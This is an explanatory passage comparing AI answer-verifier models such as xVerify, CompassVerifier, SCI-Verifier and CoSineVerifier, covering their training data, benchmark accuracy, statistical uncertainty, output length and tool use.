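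Strict verifiers score higher on a test where most responses are incorrect. Liu and colleagues report that xVerify-8B scored 83.2% accuracy and 70.7% F1 on VerifyBench-Hard. These figures and the label counts imply that it accepted about 203 of the 291 correct responses (70%) and rejected about 629 of the 709 incorrect ones (89%). If 80% of the responses had been correct and these two rates had stayed the same, its accuracy would have been about 74%.

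Papers calculate F1 differently, so it helps less here than it should. Zheng and colleagues report the same accuracy for xVerify-8B on the same test, with an F1 of 79.6%. By the usual definition, the verifier would have to correctly accept about 328 responses to get that score, but the test has only 291 correct responses. The score fits if they averaged the F1 for "correct" and the F1 for "incorrect", which gives a higher figure. F1 scores from the two papers are therefore not comparable.

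### Sampling error

A test set is a sample, and another 1,000 items of the same kind would give a slightly different score. For accuracy p on n items, the standard error, a measure of this variation, is:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With 1,000 items, the standard error of an accuracy score is 1.1 points at 85% accuracy and 0.9 points at 90%. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, so for a score of 88% on 1,000 items it runs from about 86% to 90%. For the 168 items of Principia VerifyBench, the standard error at 94% accuracy is 1.8 points.

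If two verifiers had taken separate tests of 1,000 items, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be about 1.4 points, and a two-point lead could easily be chance. But they normally judge the same items, and a paired test makes use of that. Items that both get right or both get wrong reveal nothing about which verifier is better. If b items are right only for the first verifier and c only for the second, the difference in accuracy is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is:

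paired standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Suppose b is 30 and c is 10 on a test of 1,000 items. The lead is two points, with a paired standard error of 0.6 points and a 95% interval from about 0.8 to 3.2, so the lead is probably real. Pairing improves precision most when the two verifiers make mostly the same mistakes, as one model with and without written reasoning may well do.

Zhao and colleagues raised their verifier's accuracy on VerifyBench-Hard from 90.5% to 92.4% by adding a stage of code. The separate intervals for the two accuracies overlap, at 88.5% to 92.2% and 90.6% to 93.9%. The paired interval for the gain is 1.1 to 2.8 points, because the code corrected 19 verdicts and spoiled none. Readers can't calculate a paired interval from a paper that gives only the two accuracies, because they need the number of verdicts corrected and the number spoiled.

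Neither formula accounts for mistakes in the labels. Zhao and colleagues examined 80 cases where their finished system disagreed with these test sets' labels, and attributed 53 to wrong labels or ambiguous questions. They were judging their own system's errors, so the true number may be lower. But if even half of the remaining errors are disputes of this kind, a verifier scoring above 90% can gain a point or two just by matching the annotators' conventions.

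### One verifier, several scores

Different teams report noticeably different scores for the same verifier on the same SCI-VerifyBench items. The scores should be nearly equal, because sampling error doesn't apply when the items are the same. The table compares results from Zheng and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues, and Feng, An and colleagues (2025), who call the test set Sci-Bench in *CoSineVerifier*.

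| Verifier | Zheng and colleagues | Feng and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompassVerifier-32B | 78.0% | 85.5% with reasoning, 85.3% as a label | 86.2% |
| xVerify-8B | 75.2% | 78.1% | 80.2% |

The range for CompassVerifier-32B is 8.2 points, or about 206 of the 2,500 verdicts. For xVerify-8B it is 5 points, or 125 verdicts.

Output mode doesn't explain the difference in scores. CompassVerifier-32B wrote about 213 tokens per verdict in both Zheng and colleagues' test and Feng and colleagues' reasoning run, yet its scores differ by 7.5 points. In the CoSineVerifier paper, switching from reasoning to a bare label changed its score by only 0.2 points. xVerify-8B always outputs a single token.

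Prompts are a more likely cause. Zheng and colleagues reran several models with a modified version of xVerify's prompt. CompassVerifier-32B rose from 78.0% to 81.0% on SCI-VerifyBench, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b rose from 70.3% to 78.1%. On VerifyBench-Hard, the same change lowered their scores by 3.6 and 6.4 points, and lowered one Qwen3 model's score by 13.3 points. A more lenient prompt could explain both the gains and the losses, because slightly over half of the responses in SCI-VerifyBench are correct, whereas most in VerifyBench-Hard are incorrect.

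The results in Feng and colleagues' CoSineVerifier paper partly fit this pattern. The eight models it shares with Zheng and colleagues' paper all score higher in the CoSineVerifier paper on SCI-VerifyBench, by 2.9 to 14.7 points, but most of them score lower there on VerifyBench-Hard. A shift that affects every model must come from the test setup, such as the prompt, the code that extracts the verdicts, or the copy of the data. The published details don't show which of these caused it.

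The code that reads the verdicts can affect the score, because CompassVerifier has a third option, C, for invalid responses, while SCI-VerifyBench has only two labels. Zheng and colleagues don't say how they scored a C. If their code counted it as a wrong verdict even when the response was incorrect, about 200 such cases would explain the whole gap for CompassVerifier-32B. This wouldn't explain the gap for xVerify-8B, which has no third option. The score can also depend on how the code handles unreadable output. Liu and colleagues found that xVerify stopped following instructions altogether under VerifyBench's own prompt. On VerifyBench-Hard, converting unreadable output to "incorrect" would give the right label about 71% of the time if the failures were spread evenly across the benchmark.

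These differences are large enough to change conclusions. Zheng and colleagues' SCI-Verifier-8B scored 86.28%. That is 207 more correct verdicts than CompassVerifier-32B gave in the same test, but only one more than Zhao and colleagues reported for CompassVerifier-32B. The second comparison isn't fair either, because SCI-Verifier might also have scored higher in Zhao and colleagues' setup. The earlier estimate of about 17,600 units per additional correct verdict has the same weakness, since it rises to about 32,000 with Zhao and colleagues' score for xVerify-8B.

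## Verifiers trained to output only a label

A verifier that outputs only a label does no written reasoning, so it must learn to compare answers during training. Developers usually teach it by fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on examples of one task. Chen and colleagues did this for xVerify, and Liu and colleagues did it for CompassVerifier. Each team trained models of several sizes on the same examples, so readers can estimate how much of the accuracy comes from the examples and how much from model size.

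### How xVerify learned its labels

Chen and colleagues built the VAR (Verify Answer for Reasoning) dataset by running 19 language models on 24 sets of questions, mostly in English or Chinese. The questions cover mathematics, multiple choice, short factual answers and classification (for example, deciding whether a product review is positive). The team used eight prompt templates to vary the style of the responses. Some templates included five worked examples, some asked for step-by-step reasoning, and some required a fixed closing sentence. This produced 191,600 responses, from which the team sampled its training and test sets.

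GPT-4o judged every sampled response twice, with two prompts that each asked for written reasoning before the verdict. Human annotators checked every item in the test sets, but in the training set they checked only the harder math problems and the items on which GPT-4o's two verdicts differed. Eight annotators did the work in 15 working days.

xVerify's own prompt ends with the word "Judgement:", and the model learns to continue with "Correct" or "Incorrect". It therefore learns to reach in one forward pass a verdict that GPT-4o reached after writing out its reasons. The developers still pay for written reasoning, but they pay once, when they make the data, instead of at every verdict.

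Next, Chen and colleagues added altered copies of some items so that the model would see more answer formats. They renumbered multiple-choice options with Roman or Arabic numerals and added or removed wrong options. For math, GPT-4o wrote three to five equivalent forms of an answer, such as "2.7 × 10³" and "two thousand seven hundred" for 2,700. The team also rewrote the sentence that states the final answer, using more than 1,000 combinations of wording, symbols and separators. These additions increased the training set from 36,941 to 43,204 examples.

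The team fine-tuned 14 open models from five families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, for one epoch (one pass through the data). They used QLoRA, which compresses a model's original weights to about four bits each, keeps them fixed during training, and trains a small set of added weights. QLoRA needs much less memory than full fine-tuning, which updates every weight.

QLoRA also gave better verifiers than full fine-tuning in a small comparison. On questions from outside the training data, the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored 95.5% with QLoRA and 93.0% with full fine-tuning, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 96.3% and 93.4%. Chen and colleagues suggest that full fine-tuning fits the training examples too closely. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, may also contribute to the difference. Chen and colleagues list only their QLoRA rate,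 which is five times the rate Liu and colleagues used for full fine-tuning.

### Small gains from size

Chen and colleagues tested the fine-tuned models on two sets. The test set has 6,122 items from the same sources as the training data. The generalization set has 6,468 items from seven question sets not used in training. For four of the models, they also measured accuracy before fine-tuning.

| Base model | Test set, before | Test set, after | Generalization set, before | Generalization set, after |
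|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 66.71% | 96.85% | 68.78% | 95.53% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 53.95% | 96.91% | 56.09% | 95.62% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 84.99% | 97.14% | 83.32% | 96.27% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 81.89% | 97.29% | 80.61% | 96.38% |

On the generalization set, the four models' scores differed by up to 27 points before training and by less than one point afterwards. All 14 xVerify models scored between 96.85% and 97.50% on the test set and between 95.53% and 96.65% on the generalization set. GPT-4o, with or without written reasoning, scored within a point of the smallest xVerify model on both sets. Some of the gain from training may come from learning to give a readable verdict, which a small untrained model may fail to do, rather than from comparing answers better.

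On the generalization set, the largest gain from size is at 14 billion parameters, where the Qwen model makes 72 fewer errors than the 0.5-billion model. The 32-billion model does no better than the 14-billion one. The reduction is in math, where errors fall from 157 to 83. On the other three question types combined, errors go from 132 to 134.

The 0.5-billion-parameter model is weaker on math than its overall score suggests. The published accuracy and F1 scores imply that about a fifth of the math responses in this set are correct. The 0.5-billion model accepted roughly 75% to 80% of those, and the 14-billion model accepted more than 90%. The smaller model is a reasonable choice for verifying multiple-choice answers, but on math it would reject about 20% to 25% of correct answers.

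The generalization set is also more similar to the training data than its name suggests. Its question sets are new, but the prompt templates, annotation rules and methods of altering answers are the same. Only 19% of its responses come from the four models absent from the training data. One of the seven question sets, MMLU-Redux, consists of rechecked questions from MMLU, which is in the training data, so some questions may appear in both.

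In another experiment, Chen and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, leaving only the response and the reference answer. Accuracy on the generalization set fell by 0.2 points for the 0.5-billion-parameter model and 0.5 points for a 3-billion-parameter one. They conclude that the verdict depends mainly on comparing the two answers. The result means that VAR contains few items on which the question changes the verdict, such as a task to simplify an expression. High scores on VAR are therefore weak evidence that a verifier judges such items correctly.

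### Running time

Chen and colleagues timed the models on 200 items of each question type. The xVerify model with 0.5 billion parameters took an average of 39.6 seconds per 200 items, or about 0.2 seconds each. The 7-billion model took 66.5 seconds and the 32-billion model took 90.6 seconds, although the 32-billion model ran on two graphics processors and the others on one. Allowing for the second processor, the 32-billion model used between four and five times as much computing time as the 0.5-billion model, which has one sixty-fourth as many parameters. The timings are noisy, since two xVerify models with 3 billion parameters took 40.8 and 63.6 seconds.

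For comparison, the team timed older judge models that write feedback along with a score. Prometheus-7B took 881 seconds per 200 items, 13 times as long as the xVerify model of the same size. JudgeLM-7B took 441 seconds, and Auto-J-13B took 2,847, or about 14 seconds per item. These models rate quality and don't reason about equivalence, so the comparison is only a rough guide to how long a reasoning verifier would take.

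Models don't always give a short verdict when asked for one. CompassJudger-1-7B, a general judge model, received the same prompt as xVerify but took almost five times as long as xVerify-7B, presumably because it often wrote more than the label. Fine-tuning on bare labels makes output length predictable and also improves the verdicts.

GPT-4o's labels for the same 800 items cost $1.48. xVerify-7B took 266 seconds in total, which would cost about 15 cents on a suitable processor rented at $2 an hour (an assumed price), provided the developer has enough work to keep the processor busy.

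### CompassVerifier's training examples

CompassVerifier's basic training set is the 54,420 items that Liu and colleagues set aside while building VerifierBench. As with xVerify, a larger model labeled the items by reasoning in writing. The main difference in selection is that this set excludes items that small models already judge consistently, while VAR includes many easy ones.

They then added 18,118 examples with formulas. DeepSeek-V3 rewrote each reference answer in one to three equivalent forms, for instance by removing a root from a denominator or turning a fraction into a decimal. Algebra software checked that the new forms were equal to the originals, and experts reviewed a sample.

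Another 24,294 examples target known mistakes. Experts went through about 5,000 annotated items and recorded why verifiers had misjudged them. The team grouped these reasons into types of error and wrote 34 templates, which DeepSeek-V3 used to generate new items. Some items ask for the size of a decrease, so a response of −5 should match a reference of 5. In others the answer is an interval, and a response that includes an endpoint should not match a reference that excludes it.

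These examples give CompassVerifier an advantage on VerifierBench. The error patterns came from the reasons that annotators recorded while labelling the benchmark. Liu and colleagues kept test items out of the training data, but the templates still expose CompassVerifier to the conventions behind the test's labels, which other verifiers had to infer.

The team also varied the instructions so that the model would not depend on one wording. They collected prompts for more than 20 types of task and had DeepSeek-V3 paraphrase them. To prepare the model for long responses, they removed part of the reasoning in some examples, such as the first 20% or 60%.

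CompassVerifier was also trained on the third label, "invalid", which general models handle poorly. GPT-4o's accuracy on VerifierBench falls from 76.4% with two labels to 67.7% with three, while CompassVerifier-7B's falls only from 87.5% to 85.8%. Separating invalid responses from incorrect ones helps developers because a response that hit a length limit needs a different fix from one with a wrong answer.

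Liu and colleagues trained their final models by fully fine-tuning the 3, 7 and 32 billion parameter versions of Qwen2.5 for one epoch on all 96,832 examples.

### Whether the training included written reasoning

It is unclear whether CompassVerifier was trained to produce only verdicts or also the reasoning behind them. Liu and colleagues describe the training targets as "golden judgments", which suggests verdicts alone, but they also write that DeepSeek-V3 generated the formula examples together with the reasoning behind them.

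On the project's website, Liu and colleagues offer a second mode in which CompassVerifier writes an analysis before its verdict. This doesn't establish whether CompassVerifier was trained only on labels, since the Qwen2.5 models it is built on could already write out reasoning on request. The scores below all come from the labelling mode, in which the prompt asks for only the letter A, B or C. They are good evidence of how accurate a direct label can be, but xVerify provides clearer evidence of what training on labels alone can achieve.

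### Results by answer type

CompassVerifier's average accuracy on VerifierBench, with four subject areas weighted equally, is 85.0% with 3 billion parameters, 87.5% with 7 billion and 90.8% with 32 billion. Model size affects accuracy more here than it did for xVerify on VAR, and the effect is very uneven. The table gives accuracy followed by F1, both in percent, as Liu and colleagues report them.

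| Answer type | Items | xVerify-8B | CompassVerifier-3B | CompassVerifier-7B | CompassVerifier-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 891 | 92.6 / 94.0 | 95.7 / 96.6 | 95.6 / 96.6 | 96.2 / 97.0 |
| Sequence | 468 | 88.3 / 35.3 | 87.6 / 52.5 | 90.2 / 67.1 | 93.2 / 74.6 |
| Number | 434 | 65.2 / 36.3 | 75.8 / 65.1 | 77.0 / 67.5 | 80.9 / 74.7 |
| Short text | 354 | 65.3 / 28.1 | 78.8 / 59.9 | 87.6 / 79.1 | 88.4 / 79.8 |
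| Formula | 343 | 66.6 / 24.8 | 68.8 / 57.4 | 71.1 / 61.2 | 79.9 / 71.4 |
| Several parts | 281 | 73.0 / 51.3 | 80.8 / 69.3 | 85.1 / 75.0 | 93.6 / 89.2 |
| Yes or no | 46 | 71.7 / 71.1 | 87.0 / 86.4 | 91.3 / 91.7 | 95.7 / 95.8 |

A model ten times as large adds half a point on multiple-choice answers, 11 points on formulas, and almost 13 on answers in several parts. The 32-billion-parameter model still misjudges one formula in five. Numbers and formulas make up 28% of the items but account for more than half of its errors.

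The weakness on formulas fits the theory that several dependent steps of algebra are hard to do in one forward pass. The errors on numbers are harder to attribute, because some items need a calculation and others depend on a convention. For example, the annotators marked a response as incorrect if it gave more decimal places than the reference and rounded differently. A verifier that calculates correctly can still get such an item wrong.

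Liu and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model with and without the added examples. It scored 84.0% with only the basic set, 86.7% with the formula examples added, 86.4% with the error-pattern examples added instead, and 87.5% with both. The two gains partly overlap, since they sum to 5.1 points but adding both sets raised the score by only 3.5. The full training set is 78% larger than the basic one, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of better examples from the effect of more examples. It also doesn't measure the effect of varying the prompts.

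### How xVerify does on other teams' tests

xVerify-8B scores 96.5% on VAR's generalization set and 80.8% on VerifierBench. The prompt can't explain the drop, because Liu and colleagues used xVerify's official one. Much of it must come from their selection of disputed items, which removed the easy cases that raise scores on VAR. The results by answer type suggest that gaps in the training data matter too.

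xVerify does well on multiple-choice items. The 0.5-billion version, trained on more than 12,000 multiple-choice examples, scores 95.7%, the same as CompassVerifier-3B. xVerify does worse on sequences and on answers in several parts, and its training set, VAR, has no category for either. On sequences, its F1 of 35.3% is a better guide than its accuracy of 88.3%, because most of the sequences in VerifierBench are incorrect and a program that rejected all of them would be about as accurate.

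The accuracy and F1 scores together imply that xVerify-8B also accepted at most about a fifth of the correct formulas, while CompassVerifier-32B accepted at least 70%. For short text, xVerify-8B accepted fewer than a third of the correct answers. One possible cause is that Chen and colleagues told their annotators to require an exact match for names, places and dates. A model that has learned this rule will reject differently worded answers that other annotators accept.

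VerifyBench-Hard is a fairer place to compare the two verifiers because neither team built it. Liu and colleagues report the following accuracies there, with each model using the prompt that suits it:

| Model | Before or after verifier training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Before | 65.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Before | 78.8% |
| xVerify-0.5B | After | 77.9% |
| xVerify-8B | After | 83.2% |
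| CompassVerifier-3B | After | 87.4% |
| CompassVerifier-7B | After | 88.1% |
| CompassVerifier-32B | After | 89.7% |

CompassVerifier-3B leads xVerify-8B by 4.2 points, the same margin as on VerifierBench, so its lead on VerifierBench can't be due only to having learned that benchmark's conventions. All the trained models score above the 70.9% baseline, while the untrained 7-billion-parameter model falls below it.

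When Liu and colleagues switched every model to the prompt that comes with VerifyBench, CompassVerifier-32B dropped from 89.7% to 86.8%, and xVerify failed to follow the prompt. xVerify probably failed because Chen and colleagues trained it on a single template, and it seems to have learned the task only in that form. Users can avoid the failure by keeping the original template. The restriction matters more when they want to change the rules, for example to require answers in radians, because that means writing new instructions.

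### Training data, size and output format

The scores from both projects allow several comparisons in which only one thing changes, or nearly so.

| Change | Test | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Train a 0.5-billion model on VAR | VAR generalization set | 26.8 points |
| Train a 9-billion model on VAR | VAR generalization set | 15.8 points |
| Train a 7-billion model on CompassVerifier's data | VerifyBench-Hard | 22.7 points |
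| Train a 32-billion model on CompassVerifier's data | VerifyBench-Hard | 10.9 points |
| Go from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, after training on VAR | VAR generalization set | 1.1 points |
| Go from 7 to 32 billion parameters, after CompassVerifier's training | VerifyBench-Hard | 1.6 points |
| Go from 3 to 32 billion parameters, after CompassVerifier's training | VerifierBench | 5.8 points |

Training improves accuracy much more than model size does, and it narrows the gap between large and small models. On VerifyBench-Hard, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model leads the 7-billion-parameter one by 13.4 points before training and by 1.6 points afterwards. The 1.6-point lead is 16 verdicts out of 1,000, which could be chance. On VerifierBench, the larger model's lead after training is 5.8 points, which is too large to be chance and comes mostly from answer types other than multiple choice.

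The content of the training data also matters. CompassVerifier-3B beats xVerify-8B with fewer than half the parameters. CompassVerifier was trained on over twice as many examples, which were harder and covered a wider range of answer types, and its largest leads in F1 are on short text, formulas and numbers. The two models also differ in their base models and fine-tuning methods, so the lead isn't due only to the examples.

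These trained models all output only a label, so output format can't explain the gains between them, and the scores don't measure how many of the remaining errors written reasoning would correct. Written reasoning is most likely to help with the formulas that CompassVerifier-32B still misjudges, since a model can check many of them with a few lines of algebra.

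## Verifiers trained to reason before the verdict

To learn to write that algebra, a verifier needs training examples that include the working as well as the verdict. Developers also have to keep the working short, because general reasoning models often write about a thousand tokens to compare two answers.

### Early reasoning verifiers

ByteDance Seed's *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025) describes two verifiers built to reward a large reasoning model. Seed-Verifier answers "YES" or "NO" directly, while Seed-Thinking-Verifier reasons in writing before it answers. ByteDance trained the reasoning version by reinforcement learning, treating each verdict as a problem with a known answer. Seed-Verifier sometimes accepted and sometimes rejected the same pair of equal answers, such as 2^19 and 524,288, but written reasoning made the verdicts consistent.

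On 456 human-labelled items, Seed-Verifier was 82.7% accurate and Seed-Thinking-Verifier 99.3%. But ByteDance Seed chose these items because Seed-Verifier was unstable on them, so it was bound to do badly. On the training examples, Seed-Verifier scored over 98% and Seed-Thinking-Verifier over 99%, which suggests a much smaller gap on ordinary items. ByteDance considered the accuracy worth the large amount of processor time, but published neither token counts nor the verifiers' sizes.

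Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *General-Reasoner*, built a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning verifier called general-verifier from the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. They wanted to train models on questions from physics, finance and other fields where rule-based matchers often fail, and running a large model such as Google's Gemini 2.0 for every verdict would have cost too much. According to a presentation of *General-Reasoner*, Gemini produced the training examples by giving a short answer to each question, then comparing it with the reference answer step by step and ending with a verdict. The small model learned to write the same comparison and verdict from the question and the two answers.

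General-verifier reads only a short answer that code extracts from the response, which keeps its input small. In one published example, the reference answer is 4.9 J and the extracted answer is 4.9 N·m, which is the same amount of energy. A matcher based on Math-Verify rejected the answer, and general-verifier accepted it.

Ma and colleagues also tested General-verifier and the matcher on 50,000 answers that Gemini had accepted. General-verifier accepted 78.7% and the matcher only 22.2%, with the most rejections on lists and free text. This test doesn't measure false positives, since a program that accepted everything would score 100%. Gemini also supplied the verifier's training verdicts, so the result mainly shows that the small model still rejects about one in five answers that Gemini accepts.

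A small verifier that writes out its reasoning isn't always more accurate than one that outputs only a label. Xuzhao Li and colleagues, who made the other benchmark called VerifyBench, tested a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning verifier called R1-Distill-Verifier on science and math responses. It was 81.9% accurate, compared with 88.6% for the 0.5-billion-parameter xVerify. R1-Distill-Verifier accepted 81% of the correct math responses and xVerify accepted 54%, but R1-Distill-Verifier also accepted more incorrect ones, so its math accuracy was about three points lower.

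### How SCI-Verifier learned to write briefly

Zheng and colleagues presented SCI-Verifier at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026. They started from the base versions of Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which have not been trained to follow instructions. They had about 14,000 training items available and trained the models in two stages, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

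For the fine-tuning stage, larger models wrote verdicts with explanations in a fixed format. They were told to check whether the response was cut off, repetitive or a refusal, then compare its final answer with the reference before giving a verdict. They were also told not to solve the problem themselves, which should reduce the risk of the verifier rejecting a response because it differs from the verifier's own answer.

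The team generated many explanations and kept only those that passed a check, a method called rejection sampling. To limit length, they kept only the short summary that a reasoning model typically writes after its long working. For models that don't produce separate working, they discarded explanations that were too long or poorly structured. They then trained the small models on the remaining explanations for two epochs.

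Zheng and colleagues also tried training the verifier on a large model's complete reasoning. Its output became much longer, but its accuracy did not improve. They suggest that most verification needs only a few fixed checks, so a small model gains little from copying a large model's false starts and repeated checks.

The reinforcement learning stage rewards correct verdicts. It uses DAPO, a refinement of GRPO that skips items too easy or too hard to provide a useful signal. The team used equal numbers of correct and incorrect responses, so the model couldn't earn rewards by favoring the more common label.

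The reward also includes a penalty for long output. If R_align is the reward for the verdict and P is the penalty, the total is:

R = R_align + P

The penalty depends on the number of output tokens, n:

- P = 0 if n ≤ L
- P = −λ × (n − L) / B if L < n ≤ L + B
- P = −∞ if n > L + B

Here L is the length allowed without penalty, B is the size of a buffer above it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty grows linearly from 0 to λ across the buffer and is infinite beyond it. The published settings are 2,048 tokens for the maximum length and 1,024 for the buffer, so by this formula an output of 2,560 tokens would lose half of λ. An infinite penalty would make the group average in GRPO's formula meaningless, so the code presumably uses a finite value or stops the output at the limit.

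SCI-Verifier generates about 490 tokens on average on its own test set, well below the length at which the penalty starts. The penalty must therefore mainly affect unusually long outputs, and the outputs are probably short mostly because the model was fine-tuned on short explanations.

Fine-tuning alone produced a fairly strong verifier, while reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model worked badly. Fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning was the most accurate, especially on other teams' test sets.

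### SCI-Verifier's results

Zheng and colleagues report these accuracies on SCI-VerifyBench, in percent, with the average number of output tokens.

| Verifier | Math | Physics | Chemistry | Biology | General | Overall | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCI-Verifier-4B | 86.2 | 77.4 | 83.2 | 90.8 | 89.4 | 85.4 | 485 |
| SCI-Verifier-8B | 87.6 | 79.6 | 80.6 | 94.4 | 89.2 | 86.3 | 491 |
| GPT-5 | 82.6 | 74.6 | 88.0 | 89.0 | 90.4 | 84.9 | 385 |
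| xVerify-8B | 72.8 | 55.6 | 80.8 | 83.6 | 83.0 | 75.2 | 1 |

The 8-billion-parameter version made 34 fewer errors than GPT-5 on 2,500 items, a difference that could be chance. Its overall lead over xVerify-8B is much larger. It is 24 points ahead in physics and almost 15 in math, but slightly behind in chemistry. Zheng and colleagues note that the math and physics items often require transformations such as factoring, whereas the other subjects depend more on knowledge. Written steps help with a long rearrangement, but they can't supply a missing fact, such as that two chemical notations describe the same molecule. GPT-5, which has far more knowledge, leads in chemistry by more than seven points.

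SCI-Verifier had an advantage on this test because its training data came from the same pipeline as the test data. The two sets have no items in common, but they used the same question sources, the same models to write and judge responses, and the same instructions for rewriting reference answers. The verifier could therefore learn the pipeline's conventions. For example, the rewriting instructions treat the approximation sin x ≈ x − x³/6 as an equivalent form, which many markers would reject. On a test of rewritten answers, GPT-5 scored below 50% in math and physics, while both sizes of SCI-Verifier did much better. That gap may come partly from better algebra and partly from training on thousands of similar rewrites.

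CompassVerifier-32B scored 78.0%, but it was one of the five models whose disagreements Zheng and colleagues used to select the test items. This selection lowered its score, as similar selection did for the VerifyBench-Hard judges, so SCI-Verifier-8B's 8.3-point lead over it is probably too large. GPT-5 and xVerify weren't among the five.

Results on other teams' test sets are better evidence. Zheng and colleagues ran all the verifiers below themselves.

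| Verifier | VerifierBench | Tokens | VerifyBench-Hard | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCI-Verifier-4B | 92.4% | 703 | 88.9% | 470 |
| SCI-Verifier-8B | 93.0% | 637 | 90.3% | 394 |
| GPT-5 | 91.8% | 203 | 90.4% | 246 |
| CompassVerifier-7B | 85.6% | 1 | 87.5% | 1 |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 89.9% | 1 | 88.3% | 1 |
| xVerify-8B | 78.0% | 1 | 83.2% | 1 |

SCI-Verifier-8B beats the 32-billion-parameter version of CompassVerifier by 3.1 points on VerifierBench, even though CompassVerifier has the advantage of familiar conventions there. On VerifyBench-Hard, its lead is 2.0 points, or 20 verdicts, which could be chance. It leads CompassVerifier-7B, which is close to it in size, by 7.5 points on VerifierBench and 2.8 points on VerifyBench-Hard.

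SCI-Verifier is also less sensitive to prompt wording. With a prompt adapted from xVerify, both sizes of SCI-Verifier lost less than a point on both SCI-VerifyBench and VerifyBench-Hard, while CompassVerifier-7B lost 7.2 points on VerifyBench-Hard. A developer who needs to adjust the marking rules could therefore find SCI-Verifier easier to adapt, although this experiment tested only one alternative prompt.

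### CoSineVerifier's training data

SCI-Verifier's instructions suggest testing two formulas at several numerical points when it is unclear whether they are equivalent. A model without a calculator has to do that arithmetic in text and can easily make a mistake. CoSineVerifier, which Feng and colleagues released in December 2025, can run the calculation as code instead.

The team collected 1.14 million responses, mostly to science and math questions, many of them at competition level. Three models judged each response three times: CompassVerifier-32B, Qwen3-32B and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The team kept the roughly 63,000 responses on which the nine verdicts were not unanimous. When the verdicts were closely divided, OpenAI's o3 judged the response several times, and its majority verdict became the label.

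Qwen3-32B then classified the mistakes in the wrong verdicts, and o3 grouped them into 15 types. The most common were:

| Type of error | Share |
|---|---|
| Inaccurate calculation | 25.1% |
| Failure to compare strings or sequences exactly | 19.6% |
| Wrong format | 16.1% |
| Missing parts of an answer | 16.0% |
| Rounding, or endpoints of intervals | 7.8% |

A Python interpreter can do calculations and compare strings character by character, so it could help with the two most common types of error. It can't determine whether a question permits a certain format or degree of rounding. The other ten types make up about 15% of the errors, and Feng and colleagues had o3 write extra examples of these types.

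Two labelling verifiers, with 4 and 32 billion parameters, were trained on the disputed items and about 10,000 synthetic ones. A third model, CoSineVerifier-Tool-4B, can call a Python interpreter and a unit converter before giving its verdict.

### Teaching a verifier to use tools

Feng and colleagues first trained the tool version on examples in which a model called a tool and reached the right verdict. They removed the model's internal reasoning and discarded any response longer than 200 tokens. The final 8,523 examples also included 3,000 that used no tool, so that the verifier would learn to answer some items without one. They did not train the verifier to predict the text returned by the tools, because it only has to read that text.

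Reinforcement learning came next, on harder items. In each of four rounds, o3 wrote new items modeled on known hard cases, the fine-tuned verifier attempted them, and the team kept only those it got wrong. This produced 9,456 items. The reward has one part for the verdict, 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and another that encourages tool use. Added together, they give:

| | Right verdict | Wrong verdict |
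|---|---|---|
| Used a tool | 1.5 | 0 |
| Used no tool | 1 | −0.5 |

The reward is meant to favor tool calls that lead to correct verdicts, but it adds 0.5 for a tool call whether the verdict is right or wrong. A verifier comparing two multiple-choice letters would therefore get a higher reward by running a pointless line of Python. Useful calls get a higher reward than useless ones only because the formula also rewards correct verdicts, and it has no penalty for the extra tokens.

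Training made the verifier's tool calls more effective. On items where it used a tool, its accuracy rose from 76.9% before reinforcement learning to 90.0% afterwards. Without the initial fine-tuning, the model often got stuck calling tools repeatedly, which lowered accuracy and took much longer.

### Two verdicts in detail

One of Feng and colleagues' examples asks how long a block takes to slide down a moving wedge. The response ends in 8√(5 + 2.5√3)/5 seconds, and the reference is √(1604(2 + √3)/505) seconds. The verifier proceeds as follows:

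1. It finds the two final expressions and writes a short Python program that evaluates both.
2. The interpreter runs the program in about 0.03 seconds and returns 4.887 and 3.443.
3. The verifier reads the two numbers, notes that they differ, and outputs "Incorrect".

Just before its final answer, the response also gives the time as √(8/(5 − 2.5√3)), which is about 3.456 and within 0.4% of the reference, but it then simplifies this expression incorrectly. A less careful verifier might have taken the earlier expression as the answer, allowed for a little rounding, and accepted the response. The tool is therefore useful only if the model copies the right expression into the program.

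In another example, the verifier copied the number incorrectly. The reference answer for a molecule's energy is 5.48 × 10²² electronvolts per mole, and the response gives −7.00 kilojoules per mole. The verifier dropped the minus sign and entered +7.0 into the converter, which returned 4.37 × 10²². That doesn't match the reference, so the verdict of "Incorrect" was right. If the response had been −8.78 kilojoules per mole, the same error would have produced a match, and the verifier could have accepted an answer with the wrong sign.

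### Labels and tool calls compared

Feng and colleagues report these accuracies, averaged over three runs.

| Verifier | VerifyBench | VerifyBench-Hard | SCI-VerifyBench | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoSineVerifier-4B, label | 95.7% | 85.4% | 85.9% | 1 |
| CoSineVerifier-Tool-4B | 96.6% | 91.9% | 89.7% | 95 |
| CoSineVerifier-32B, label | 95.7% | 90.0% | 86.4% | 1 |

The 4-billion-parameter tool version leads the labelling version of the same size by 0.9 points on VerifyBench, 6.5 on VerifyBench-Hard and 3.8 on SCI-VerifyBench. The tool version's output is about a fifth as long as SCI-Verifier's. With 3,000 input tokens and output priced at four times input, its verdict costs about 13% more than a label. Each additional correct verdict costs about 9,900 units on SCI-VerifyBench and about 42,000 on the easier VerifyBench. The SCI-VerifyBench figure compares with 17,600 for SCI-Verifier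 over xVerify. The tool version's costs are slightly underestimated if the 95-token output count excludes the tool's reply, which the verifier has to read as extra input.

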